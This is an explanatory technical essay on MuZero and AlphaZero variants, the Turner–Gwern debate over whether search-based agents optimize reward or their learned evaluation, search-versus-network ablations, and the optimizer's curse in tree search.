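Other successors changed how the search handles actions. Sampled MuZero, introduced in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021), searches over a sample of the possible actions, so it can control simulated robots whose movements vary continuously. Gumbel MuZero (2022) uses the Gumbel method to divide up MuZero's simulations, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* describes a version that combines it with the chance outcomes of Stochastic MuZero. *OptionZero* (2025) adds learned options, sequences of several actions that the search can treat as a single step.

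EfficientZero adapts MuZero to small amounts of data. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, argue that rewards, values and search probabilities give the model too little to learn from when the agent has played for only two hours. They made three changes:

- A new loss term pushes the hidden state predicted by g towards the one that h computes from the real next observation. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to match at every step, still without reconstructing the image.
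- The network predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In the game Pong, for example, it is easy to tell that a player will miss the ball but hard to tell on exactly which frame the point will be lost.
- The program uses the learned model to correct value targets that come from games played by older versions of the agent.

After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero's mean score was about 190% of the human tester's, and its median was slightly above human level. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control.

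MuZero Unplugged uses reanalyse to learn from a fixed set of recorded games without playing any new ones. According to *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), it set new records both in this setting and when it could also play new games. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) kept the learned model but replaced the tree search with a one-step lookahead. On recorded Atari games, the one-step method scored 43% higher than MuZero Unplugged and took one hour to reach a benchmark score that MuZero Unplugged reached in 17.8 hours.

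## Does AlphaZero optimize the game result or its own evaluation of positions?

AlphaZero's search favors moves with a high Q, which is an average of leaf scores. When those scores come from the value function, the search maximizes the network's estimate of the game result, which can be wrong. It would maximize the result itself if the scores came from finished games.

### Where the objective enters

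The objective can reach an agent's play through five parts of the program:

| Part | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Finished games in the search tree | The rules supply the result | The search has no rules, so the network's predictions stand in for them |
| Reward predictor | None | Predicts the points for each action in Atari; plays no role in board games |
| Value function | Estimates the final result | Estimates the final result, or in Atari the discounted points to come |
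| Policy prior | Imitates earlier searches | Imitates earlier searches |
| Training targets | Results of self-play games, and search probabilities | Results or observed points, the search's own later estimates in Atari, and search probabilities |

AlphaZero uses real game results when a simulation reaches the end of a game and when a training game finishes. MuZero uses them only in training. The policy prior depends on them least directly, because its term in the loss contains no game result.

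In Atari, even a perfect value function would estimate the discounted sum of future points rather than the game's final score. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, a point that arrives 231 actions from now counts half as much as an immediate one, though both add equally to the final score.

### Finished games in a search of 800 simulations

In the middle of a chess game, AlphaZero's search rarely reaches a real result. If each side has 40 moves left, for example, a line in the search tree must be 80 plies long (a ply is one move by one player) to reach the end of the game.

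The length of the main line depends on the share of each position's simulations that go to its most-visited reply. If the share is 70%, 800 simulations fall to less than one after 19 plies. At 80% this takes 30 plies, and at 90% it takes 64. The share also tends to be lower deeper in the tree, where positions have fewer simulations and the search stays closer to the prior. Unless the replies are nearly forced, the search stops far short of the end of the game.

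Some games end sooner. A blunder can allow a quick checkmate, although a good prior rarely sends simulations into blunders. A draw by repetition takes at least eight plies if the current position has occurred only once. A reasonable guess is that a search from a quiet middlegame position reaches no finished games, while one from a sharp position reaches them in perhaps 1% of the 800 simulations. Even then, the network would supply 99% of the scores.

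Near the end of a game, most of AlphaZero's 800 simulations may end in a real win rather than a network evaluation, because the search keeps returning to a forced checkmate once the tree contains one. This can't happen in MuZero, where even the wins found in search are predictions.

### The disagreement between Turner and Gwern

In March 2024 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued online that people misunderstand what reward does. In the most useful modern forms of reinforcement learning, he wrote, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and nobody has used it to train a system that intentionally seeks reward. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected that this ignores agents that plan, such as AlphaZero. Turner replied that his claim holds for AlphaZero too. His argument has four steps:

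- Reward trains the leaf evaluator, which is the value function.
- When the agent plays, its search builds on the evaluator's estimates.
- The evaluator may have learned to track something that went along with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces.
- Most of the agent's optimization comes from the evaluator, and little of it comes from searching over actual rewards. Turner noted that AlphaZero was still extremely good without MCTS.

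He concluded that the trained system as a whole does not directly optimize the reward signal. He would have agreed with Gwern if most of the optimization came from MCTS on real rewards.

Gwern argued as follows:

- MCTS is asymptotically optimal, meaning that it finds the best move if it runs for long enough.
- A growing tree approaches the complete game tree, in which every branch ends in a real result, so errors in the evaluator wash out.
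- If the evaluator overrates captures, the search will discover the positions where capturing is a mistake and stop doing it there.
- The network is a cache, a store of answers that saves the search from computing them again. Adding a cache to a function does not change what the function computes.
- The evaluator's estimates come from reward in the first place.

For Gwern, then, reward is the system's primary target, and an evaluator that sometimes makes mistakes is no evidence of a different one.

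They agree about how the program works, and Turner suspected that they were partly using the same words differently. One remaining disagreement is whether to judge a system by what it does with the computation it has or by what it would do with unlimited computation. In the same discussion, Turner accepted that AIXI, an idealised agent that nobody can build, maximises reward in theory, but he did not count it as a real example of a reward maximiser because it uses computing power inefficiently.

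The calculation above supports Turner's premise about leaf scores, at least for the middlegame, but it does not establish that the evaluator does most of the optimization. That would require measuring how much strength the search adds. A search can combine hundreds of imperfect evaluations into a better choice than any single evaluation would give, for example by finding the reply that traps a queen. Gwern made a related point: a program with a large search budget can beat a copy of itself with a small one, even though both use the same frozen network.

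### What the convergence theorem assumes

Gwern's claim about unlimited search has a basis in a theorem from *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006). The paper treats every position in the search tree as a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying new machines against using the best one so far. Its algorithm, UCT, picks the move with the highest sum of average payoff and a bonus proportional to √(ln t / s), where t is the number of visits to the position and s is the number of visits to the move.

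The theorem covers problems that last at most D steps, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the bonus multiplied by D. After n simulations, the error in the average payoff is of order log(n)/n, and the probability of choosing the wrong move goes to zero as n grows. The proof works up from the bottom of the tree. With one move left, the payoffs are steady and a standard bandit result applies. One level higher, the payoffs drift because the choices below are still changing, but the payoffs settle as those choices improve.

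This proof has a gap. Kocsis and Szepesvári omitted most of the details for lack of space, and *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) traced the problem to a step that needs certain random quantities to be conditionally independent, but they are not. The paper proves convergence for a different bonus, proportional to t^(1/4)/√s, and describes AlphaGo Zero's bonus, which grows as √t/s, as qualitatively similar. Its analysis covers environments without chance events. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), later work extended such results to environments with them.

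Neither theorem covers AlphaZero's exact rule, but an informal argument supports the same conclusion. As long as every legal move has a prior above zero, PUCT keeps returning to each one, so the tree eventually contains every possible continuation. The network's value for a position enters the averages only once, when the search adds that position, so its weight shrinks as real results accumulate. The share of visits that goes to inferior moves also shrinks, roughly as 1/√N. Gwern is right about this limit for AlphaZero if the search can use the true rules. MuZero's search would instead converge on the best move according to its learned model, which may not be the best move in the game.

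The result of Shah and colleagues also shows what happens when the tree cannot grow any deeper. Suppose the value function is wrong by at most ε₀ at the leaves of a tree with a fixed depth. After n simulations, the error at the current position is at most

δ · ε₀ + O(1/√n)

where δ is a number below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree. More simulations shrink the second term but leave the first alone. The reduction δ comes from discounting, so with MuZero's Atari discount and a tree ten actions deep it is 0.997¹⁰, or about 0.97. Chess has no discount, and a bound of this kind would then promise no reduction at all. It is a worst case, since errors at different leaves often cancel out, but extra simulations only guarantee a correction if they also reach further into the game.

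### How far real searches are from the limit

Kocsis and Szepesvári measured how many simulations it took to find the right move in random game trees with two to eight moves per position and up to 20 plies. The number grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per position and D is the depth. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so with 80 plies to go, the formula gives 35⁴⁰, or about 10⁶² simulations. AlphaZero searches 60,000 positions per second, or 3.6 million in a minute.

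Chess is not a random tree, and AlphaZero's learned prior and value function remove the need for most of those 10⁶² simulations. But then the program plays well at practical simulation budgets because of what the network has learned, while Gwern's argument from the limit depends on the network no longer mattering.

Convergence can be even slower in unfavorable cases. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem in which UCT collects poor rewards for an extremely long time before it finds the best one. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the proof and extended it to AlphaZero's rule. In a version with 20 steps, the player can stop or continue at each step. Stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end gives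 1. With equal priors and an exploration constant of 4, their formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or about 10⁷⁷, before the search first reaches the reward of 1. (The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸, which seems to come from using natural logarithms instead of the formula's base-2 logarithms.) An exhaustive search of a tree with 20 steps and two choices per step needs only about a million simulations.

The example shows that a guarantee about unlimited search implies very little about a search of 800 simulations, or even a billion. It doesn't describe a normal chess position, though, because the search has no value function to guide it, and a program could escape the trap by never visiting the same finished game twice.

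### When the result and the evaluation disagree

If the value function is accurate, the move that maximises it also maximises the expected result. The two descriptions of AlphaZero predict different moves only when the evaluation is wrong in a way that the search cannot detect.

In a chess fortress, one side is far ahead in material but cannot break through. Suppose a value function rates such a position at +0.7 for the stronger side, although the game will be drawn and its true value is 0. The fifty-move rule makes the draw official only after 100 plies without a capture or a pawn move, so a search that goes 20 or 30 plies deep does not reach it. The search finds the same fortress at every leaf, and its average score is also +0.7. Given a choice between this position and another with a true and estimated value of +0.5, AlphaZero would choose the fortress. In this case it is optimizing its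 own evaluation. An unlimited search would find the draw, as Gwern says, but a search of 800 simulations would not. Some errors in real programs survive far larger searches.

Gwern's comparison with a cache is also inaccurate here, because an ordinary cache returns exactly what the function would have returned, while AlphaZero's value function returns an approximation. It does this even for positions that no search has examined. The comparison works better for training, where the agent can correct errors in a second way. The value function will learn to rate the fortress near 0 if self-play games often reach it and end in draws, but this correction stops when training stops.

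Gwern's best example for his side comes from Go. Programs that use MCTS became known for giving up territory when they were ahead, to make the win safer, and for taking big risks when they were behind. These programs score only wins and losses, so they may choose moves that a human player might see as blunders. Suppose one move wins by a single point 98% of the time, and another wins by twenty points 90% of the time. On AlphaZero's scale the first is worth 0.96 and the second 0.80, so the program chooses the first.

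This behavior is strong evidence that the reward shapes how the programs play, and that they have not simply learned to collect territory. It is weaker evidence that search corrects the evaluator. Early MCTS programs scored each leaf by playing a quick game from it, so every score was a real result, although of weak play. AlphaZero's value function learned from wins and losses, so AlphaZero would prefer the narrow win even if its search never reached a finished game. The behavior is therefore evidence against Turner's suggestion that the evaluator might track something like captured pieces, but not against his point about where the leaf scores come from.

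### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, another alignment researcher, distinguished these two sources of skill in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture. Direct optimization works out an answer when the problem arises, for instance by searching through possible moves. Amortized optimization learns a function from a set of problems and their solutions, then applies it to new problems. The learning takes a lot of computation, but each answer afterwards takes little.

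With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortized optimizer becomes a perfect model of the solutions in its training data, which may not include the best one. In Millidge's chess example, a pure MCTS program needs only the rules and an enormous amount of computation, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games.

Millidge regards AlphaGo and EfficientZero as hybrids, with a core of direct optimization that relies heavily on amortization. The policy prior and the value function are the amortized parts.

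AlphaZero combines direct and amortized optimization. It chooses moves by direct optimization, searching afresh in every position, and it can find moves to which the prior gave a low probability. But the quantity it maximizes is mostly amortized, because the leaf scores come from a function learned in earlier games. In the middlegame, AlphaZero therefore directly optimizes an amortized estimate of the result. As its search starts to reach the end of the game, it increasingly optimizes the result itself.

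Millidge also argues that reward is the target of a direct optimizer, and that aligning one depends on getting the reward function right. In a hybrid, the reward function is only part of the target, because the value function still reflects the reward used in training, as in the earlier example of a player who must win.

### Training the network for score alone

AlphaZero's training does not maximise the game result directly either. Its loss measures prediction error, on the assumption that better predictions lead to better play. *AlphaZeroES* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) tested this assumption by replacing the loss with the agent's score while keeping the search and network design the same.

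Ordinary gradient-based training does not work through a search, because the search makes discrete choices. Martin and Sandholm used an evolution strategy instead. It makes a random change to the network's weights and plays an episode, makes the opposite change and plays another, and then moves the weights towards the version that scored higher. It does this for many random changes at once and averages the results. Because the updates depend only on the episode scores, the value function does not have to predict anything.

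They compared the two training methods on five single-player tasks, using the search from Gumbel MuZero with the true rules of each task and 8 simulations per move. They did ten four-hour runs per setting and tried a wide range of learning rates. In navigation, the agent had to reach as many targets as possible on a grid. In Sokoban, it pushed boxes onto marked squares. The other three tasks were geometric puzzles: finding a short tour of 20 cities, choosing 20 of 40 points so that no point is far from a chosen one, and choosing 20 of 40 points that are as far apart as possible. The agent trained for score did better on all five tasks after the same number of episodes, and the researchers call the improvement dramatic.

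In a longer version of the paper, Martin and Sandholm (2024) also tracked what happened to the two parts of AlphaZero's usual loss while the agent trained only for score:

| Task | Error in predicting the score | Mismatch between prior and search |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | No noticeable fall | No noticeable fall |
| Sokoban | No noticeable fall | No noticeable fall |
| Tour of cities | Fell, but less than in AlphaZero | Fell about as much as in AlphaZero |
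| Points near a chosen one | Hardly fell | Hardly fell |
| Points far apart | Did not fall | Fell about as much as in AlphaZero |

In four of the five tasks, the better agent's value function had learned little or nothing about predicting the agent's score. The search averaged that function's outputs and favoured moves with high averages, which worked because training had selected outputs that lead a search of 8 simulations to good moves. The search was maximising poor estimates of the reward, while training maximised the reward itself. Gwern's description of the network as a cache doesn't fit these agents, since in three of the tasks the prior barely moved towards the search's results. Martin and Sandholm suggest that strong play may not require consistent predictions, and may be easier to achieve without them.

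These experiments were small. The networks had hidden layers of only 16 units, which may have been too few to predict the score well, and evolution strategies may work less well on networks the size of AlphaZero's. Accurate values might also matter much more with 800 simulations and an opponent. An agent trained this way could be harder to retarget than AlphaZero. Its search adds real rewards to the network's values, but its training doesn't keep the two on the same scale, so a programmer who changed the rewards could not predict how much weight the search would give them.

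## How much of the playing strength is in the networks, and how much in the search?

Researchers have mostly answered this question with ablations, experiments that remove or weaken one part of a system and measure how much playing strength is lost. The most direct ablation removes the tree search and has the network choose moves on its own.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Silver and colleagues tested the final version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days, without search. The raw network evaluated each position once and played the move with the highest prior. They rated it against several complete programs, which had five seconds per move, on the Elo scale. This scale turns the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time.

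| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (same method, plus human games and features) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

The raw network was 89 Elo points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. By the Elo formula, it would win about 37% of games between them. It was 2,130 points weaker than its own complete program, and would win roughly one game in 200,000 against it if the formula held over so large a gap.

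Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, because the scale has no natural zero, so the network's 3,055 points out of 5,185 do not mean that it supplies 59% of the strength. It is more useful to compare the points lost by removing the search with the points gained by improving the network while keeping the search the same. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games and gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search. Changing from the older convolutional design to a residual one added over 600 points, and using one network for both policy and value instead of two added about 600 more. Together these changes added about 1,200 points, over half of the 2,130 that the final program lost without its search.

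The networks and the search also strengthen each other. In the paper on the original AlphaGo, Silver (2016) reports that AlphaGo's networks, without any lookahead, played at the level of the best Monte Carlo programs of the time, which had no such networks and simulated thousands of random games for each move. Combining the networks with search produced a program that beat a professional.

Testing the network without search at playing time understates how much search contributes to its strength. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the search results in 29 million self-play games, so much of the raw network's 3,055 rating comes from those earlier searches. To measure that contribution, researchers also have to remove the search during training.

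### MuZero with the search switched off at different stages

MuZero uses search to produce the move probabilities that its policy prior learns to imitate, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves when the finished agent plays. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated the effects of these uses by training versions of MuZero that used search for only some of them.

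The eight tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks. The control tasks were Acrobot (swinging up and balancing a double pendulum), Cheetah (running) and Humanoid (standing). Scores are scaled so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100. All three versions in the table play their test games from the policy prior, without search.

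| Task | Search for both training purposes | Search only for learning targets | Search only for choosing training moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
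| Median | 90.3 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

A fourth version learned from a one-step lookahead instead of a deep search and always played from the prior. Its median score was 46.7. Using deep search only in training closes over half of the gap between this version and full MuZero, and the network then scores above 87 in six of the eight tasks. In a separate test on the seven tasks other than Go, searching during play raised the score by 7.4 points. Schrittwieser and colleagues had also found a consistent gap between play with and without search in Ms. Pacman.

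Choosing training moves by search helps because a better player gets further into the game, so the network learns from the positions that matter there. In five tasks, this helped more than using search to produce learning targets, while the targets helped more in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go. Search-based targets can be essential in Sokoban, where a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. The version that learned from one-step targets solved no Sokoban puzzles.

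The exceptions were Acrobot and 9×9 Go, where the agent lost much of its score when it stopped searching in test games. In Go, full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, and the raw network won 40%. The 55.5 in the table is the second win rate as a percentage of the first. In Elo terms, the drop is only about 235 points, roughly a ninth of what AlphaGo Zero lost without search on the full board. The two experiments differ in board size, training and thinking time, and this MuZero used only 150 simulations per move. "Percent of full strength" depends heavily on which full-strength agent and which scale are used.

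The raw AlphaGo Zero network always played the move with the highest prior probability, while Hamrick and colleagues sampled moves in proportion to the prior. Sampling sometimes picks a move with a low prior probability, so their results may understate how well the networks can play.

MuZero's hidden states don't have to represent the real board or screen, so these results might have applied only to MuZero. To check, the researchers repeated part of the experiment with a model that also had to reconstruct the agent's observations. The agent usually began improving sooner, but the overall pattern was the same.

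### How little search the training needs

The search that trains the network can also be shallow. Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the tree to one, two, three or five moves while keeping the number of simulations the same, and then tested the resulting prior without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and two moves were enough for a reasonable result even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees still helped in those two games, as well as in Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but they lowered performance in Minipacman. In another test, the agent used the PUCT rule only for the first move of each simulation and sampled the later moves from the prior, which lowered performance only in 9×9 Go.

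The number of simulations mattered more. Training with more simulations produced a better prior up to a point, but in many tasks too many made it worse. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move seemed to be enough to learn well.

Ordinary MuZero usually can't learn with so few simulations. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) reports that it failed to learn 9×9 Go with 16 or fewer simulations per move, and failed in Ms. Pacman with four or fewer. The paper illustrates the problem with an example in which three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and true values of 0, 0 and 1. A player who samples from the prior scores 0.2 on average. A search that spends its two simulations on the two likeliest moves never tries the third, and scores 0. Training the network on that search makes it worse.

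Gumbel MuZero avoids this by drawing its candidate moves from the prior, without repeats. With two draws, the third move in the example is a candidate about 49% of the time. If the search then takes the candidate with the best value, it scores 0.49 on average. The algorithm also gives some weight to the prior, so its average score lies between 0.2 and 0.49, as long as the values are right.

With this change the agent learned reliably from two simulations per move, both in 9×9 Go, which has up to 82 possible moves, and in Ms. Pacman. In Go, the agent used two simulations only in training. Danihelka and colleagues gave every agent 800 simulations per move when they measured its strength. In Ms. Pacman the score came from the training games, so the agent was also scored while playing with two simulations.

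*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) removed the deep search completely. Its agent learns a model, as MuZero does, but uses it mainly to help train the network. It updates its policy with a rule related to the regularized problem that MCTS approximately solves, and it chooses actions directly from the policy network. It matched MuZero's results on Atari while running about as fast as agents that have no model, so a good policy for these games doesn't require tree search in training or in play. This doesn't show the same for Go, where Hamrick and colleagues found that search was useful at every stage.

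### Trading training for search in Hex

If enough training lets a network do without some of its search, it should be possible to measure how much training replaces a given amount of search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and try to connect their own two opposite sides.

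Jones chose Hex because changing the board size makes the game easier or harder without changing the rules. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other, 1,024 games per pair, to rate them. The best ones also played about evenly against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

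In these matches every agent searched 64 positions per move. In the range where training still helped, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, and an agent with twice its opponent's training computation won roughly two thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports similar scaling with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

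Jones then took snapshots of networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Larger searches made the same network substantially stronger. With ten times as much training computation, a network needed only about one-fifteenth as much search computation to reach the same rating, down to a minimum of one position per move. Equivalently, ten times as much search could replace about seven times as much training.

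These are ratios, and training uses far more computation than the search for a single move. Suppose an agent uses 15 million units of computation for training and 15 units per move for search. By Jones's ratios, an agent trained with 150 million units could play equally well with 1 unit of search per move. It saves 14 units per move, so it takes about 9.6 million moves to make up for the extra 135 million units of training. For a single match, a bigger search takes much less computation than more training.

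Jones had expected search to need less computation than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so regularly. His explanation was that a search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the answers for all the positions the agent might meet. This is also the difference between direct optimization (search) and amortized optimization (training).

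The trade-off between training and search may be different in other games. Hex has very simple rules, and even the largest board in the study was small enough for a computer to play perfectly. Jones's network also learned from searches of 64 positions in every training run, so his result shows how much search a well-trained agent can give up when it plays, but not how strong an agent would be if it trained without search.

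### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test because nobody knows how to play it perfectly. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the evaluations that Stockfish 16 produces by extensive search. Their largest network was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters. It learned from 15 billion examples of a position, a move and Stockfish's score for that move, taken from 10 million games. It plays without building a tree of continuations.

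This network reached a rating of 2,895 at blitz (fast chess) on the chess site Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster-level play but limit the claim to games against humans. The network didn't fully close the gap to Stockfish 16, and they did not know whether a larger one would. It would also do badly in computer tournaments because it is slow.

Engines that search have much higher ratings. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of language models that play chess, gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. These ratings come from a different list, with different opponents and longer games, so subtracting 2,895 from them does not show how much strength search adds.

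Puzzles allow a more direct comparison with AlphaZero. On 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where the player has to find a known sequence of best moves, the 270-million-parameter network beat AlphaZero running without search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) changed only how Stockfish's scores were converted into training targets, and the retrained network closed the gap to AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Equal puzzle scores do not imply equal strength, because puzzles are mostly tactical and last only a few moves, while in a whole game one serious mistake can undo forty good moves.

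Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that, without search, Leela's networks play better than their own. Leela's developers built those networks specifically to play well, and trained them with self-play and MCTS. BT4, a recent network in the series, has 15 transformer layers and takes the board's 64 squares as its input sequence. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) attributes grandmaster-level strength to BT4's policy network alone, and reports that it won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. Five wins are weak evidence of that strength, because a player rated just 200 points above the opponent would win all five about a quarter of the time.

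Some knowledge may even be easier to learn than to find by search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives an example of a fortress, a kind of position that ordinary search can fail on. The paper's network, CF-240M, finds the only move that draws and evaluates the position as a draw. The researchers chose this one position to illustrate the network's strengths, so it doesn't show how often the network gets fortresses right.

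All of these chess systems used search in training. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's searches, and Leela's from its own. The results show that a network can store much of what a search finds and play well without searching during the game, but not that a system can reach this level without using search at some stage.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A raw network may also do something like searching within a single evaluation. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. One of their methods, activation patching, replaces some of the network's internal numbers for one position with those from another and measures how its choice of move changes. The choice depended unusually strongly on the numbers stored for squares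 where pieces would land later in the best line. Blocking a single connection that carried information between squares also made the network much less likely to choose the right move. In many tactical positions, the network uses information about future moves to choose the present one.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which they would call search, and they could not describe its algorithm precisely. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network does consider several lines, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it does so varies greatly from position to position. The network also does not always act on its look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the experiments on "forgotten" puzzles to see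 whether the look-ahead had failed there or had worked normally and been overridden by something else. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

Deleting the tree search from a program like Leela may leave a second, learned form of look-ahead running inside the network, so the boundary between network and search is less clear than the ablations suggest. The learned form is also harder to modify. A programmer can change how AlphaZero's tree search scores a finished game, but the algorithm inside Leela's network is spread over its weights, and none of these studies has isolated a part that holds its objective.

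### What a strong network is strong at

Researchers who say that an agent's competence is in its network usually mean that the agent loses little when they remove the search. Each such result holds for a particular search budget. Hamrick and colleagues' Minipacman agent did nearly as well with no simulations as with its usual ten, whereas AlphaGo Zero lost 2,130 Elo points without search because its complete program had time for thousands of simulations.

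How much search helps also depends on the positions. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, some from the same random generator and one made by hand in a different style. With the learned model, more search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations and then made them much worse. With a perfect simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores leveled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes. The perfect simulator could not make up for a value function and a prior that had not learned about such mazes.

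The same researchers replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every move at one depth before going deeper and does not use the prior. Sokoban has five actions, so after five simulations this search has tried each action once, and it picks the one with the highest value. It did substantially worse than playing from the prior without search. The same happened in other tasks, even with the perfect simulator. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function is often wrong about moves the prior would seldom choose, because the agent rarely made those moves in training.

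AlphaZero shows the same weakness in much smaller games. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) studied this by training AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), AlphaZero played optimally with search but considerably worse when it sampled its moves from the policy network. Its value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In one example, the policy network picked a winning move while the value function predicted a loss.

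All of these experiments trained and tested the networks on the same objective, either winning or collecting points. A raw network that keeps 90% of an agent's score on that objective could keep much less on another, since its prior would still favor the old moves. The part of the score that disappears without search, such as AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 Elo points, may not be a general skill that would carry over either. The breadth-first experiment shows that search can do worse than no search when it loses the prior that keeps it near familiar moves.

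## Does more search correct a wrong evaluation or make it worse?

Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search did badly even with a perfect simulator. With exact rules, a search predicts the next positions correctly, but the value function can still misjudge them. A larger search has more chances to discover that a move is bad, but also more chances to reach a position that the value function overrates.

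### Choosing the best of many noisy estimates

Suppose two moves are equally good, and the value function rates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. Although each estimate is right on average, the higher of the two is too high on average, because a positive error makes a move more likely to be chosen. The estimates differ by 2σ/√π on average, and the higher one is half that difference above their midpoint, so the search overrates its choice by an average of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. This average error rises to 1.54σ with ten equally good moves and 2.51σ with a hundred.

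*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimated value and the one they choose tends to turn out worse than estimated. The effect weakens as the options' true values get further apart. In a correction to the paper's figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the true values are equal, the estimate for the chosen option is 0.85 too high on average. This falls to 0.54 if neighboring values are 1 apart, and to 0.07 if they are 3 apart. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%.

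Overrating moves does no harm when they are all equally good, but it does when the value function is more reliable about some moves than others. Suppose a safe move is worth 0.3 and the value function estimates it exactly, while ten risky moves are each worth 0 and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.25. At least one risky move then looks better than the safe one 71% of the time. With a hundred risky moves this is practically certain, so a program that considers more risky moves chooses worse.

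Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand and moves unreliable estimates the most. If the program halved its estimates of the ten risky moves, it would choose one of them only 8% of the time. AlphaZero's search makes no such correction. Each evaluation is a single number with no measure of its reliability, and the search weights all evaluations equally in its averages.

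### When deeper search decides worse

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which programs using minimax search, the method that alpha-beta search speeds up, made worse decisions when they looked further ahead. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews these results.

A simplified game shows how errors can grow. Every position has two moves, the wins and losses at the bottom of the tree are independent of each other, and the player to move can win 61.8% of the positions at every depth. The evaluation misjudges 5% of positions at random. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, so misjudging either of them is enough to make a lost position look won. When the program looks one move ahead, it therefore misjudges 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of lost positions. It misjudges only 3.7% of won positions,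 but its overall error rate still rises to 6.0%, and it keeps rising with depth:

| Moves searched ahead | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 7.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% |
| 6 | 14.9% |

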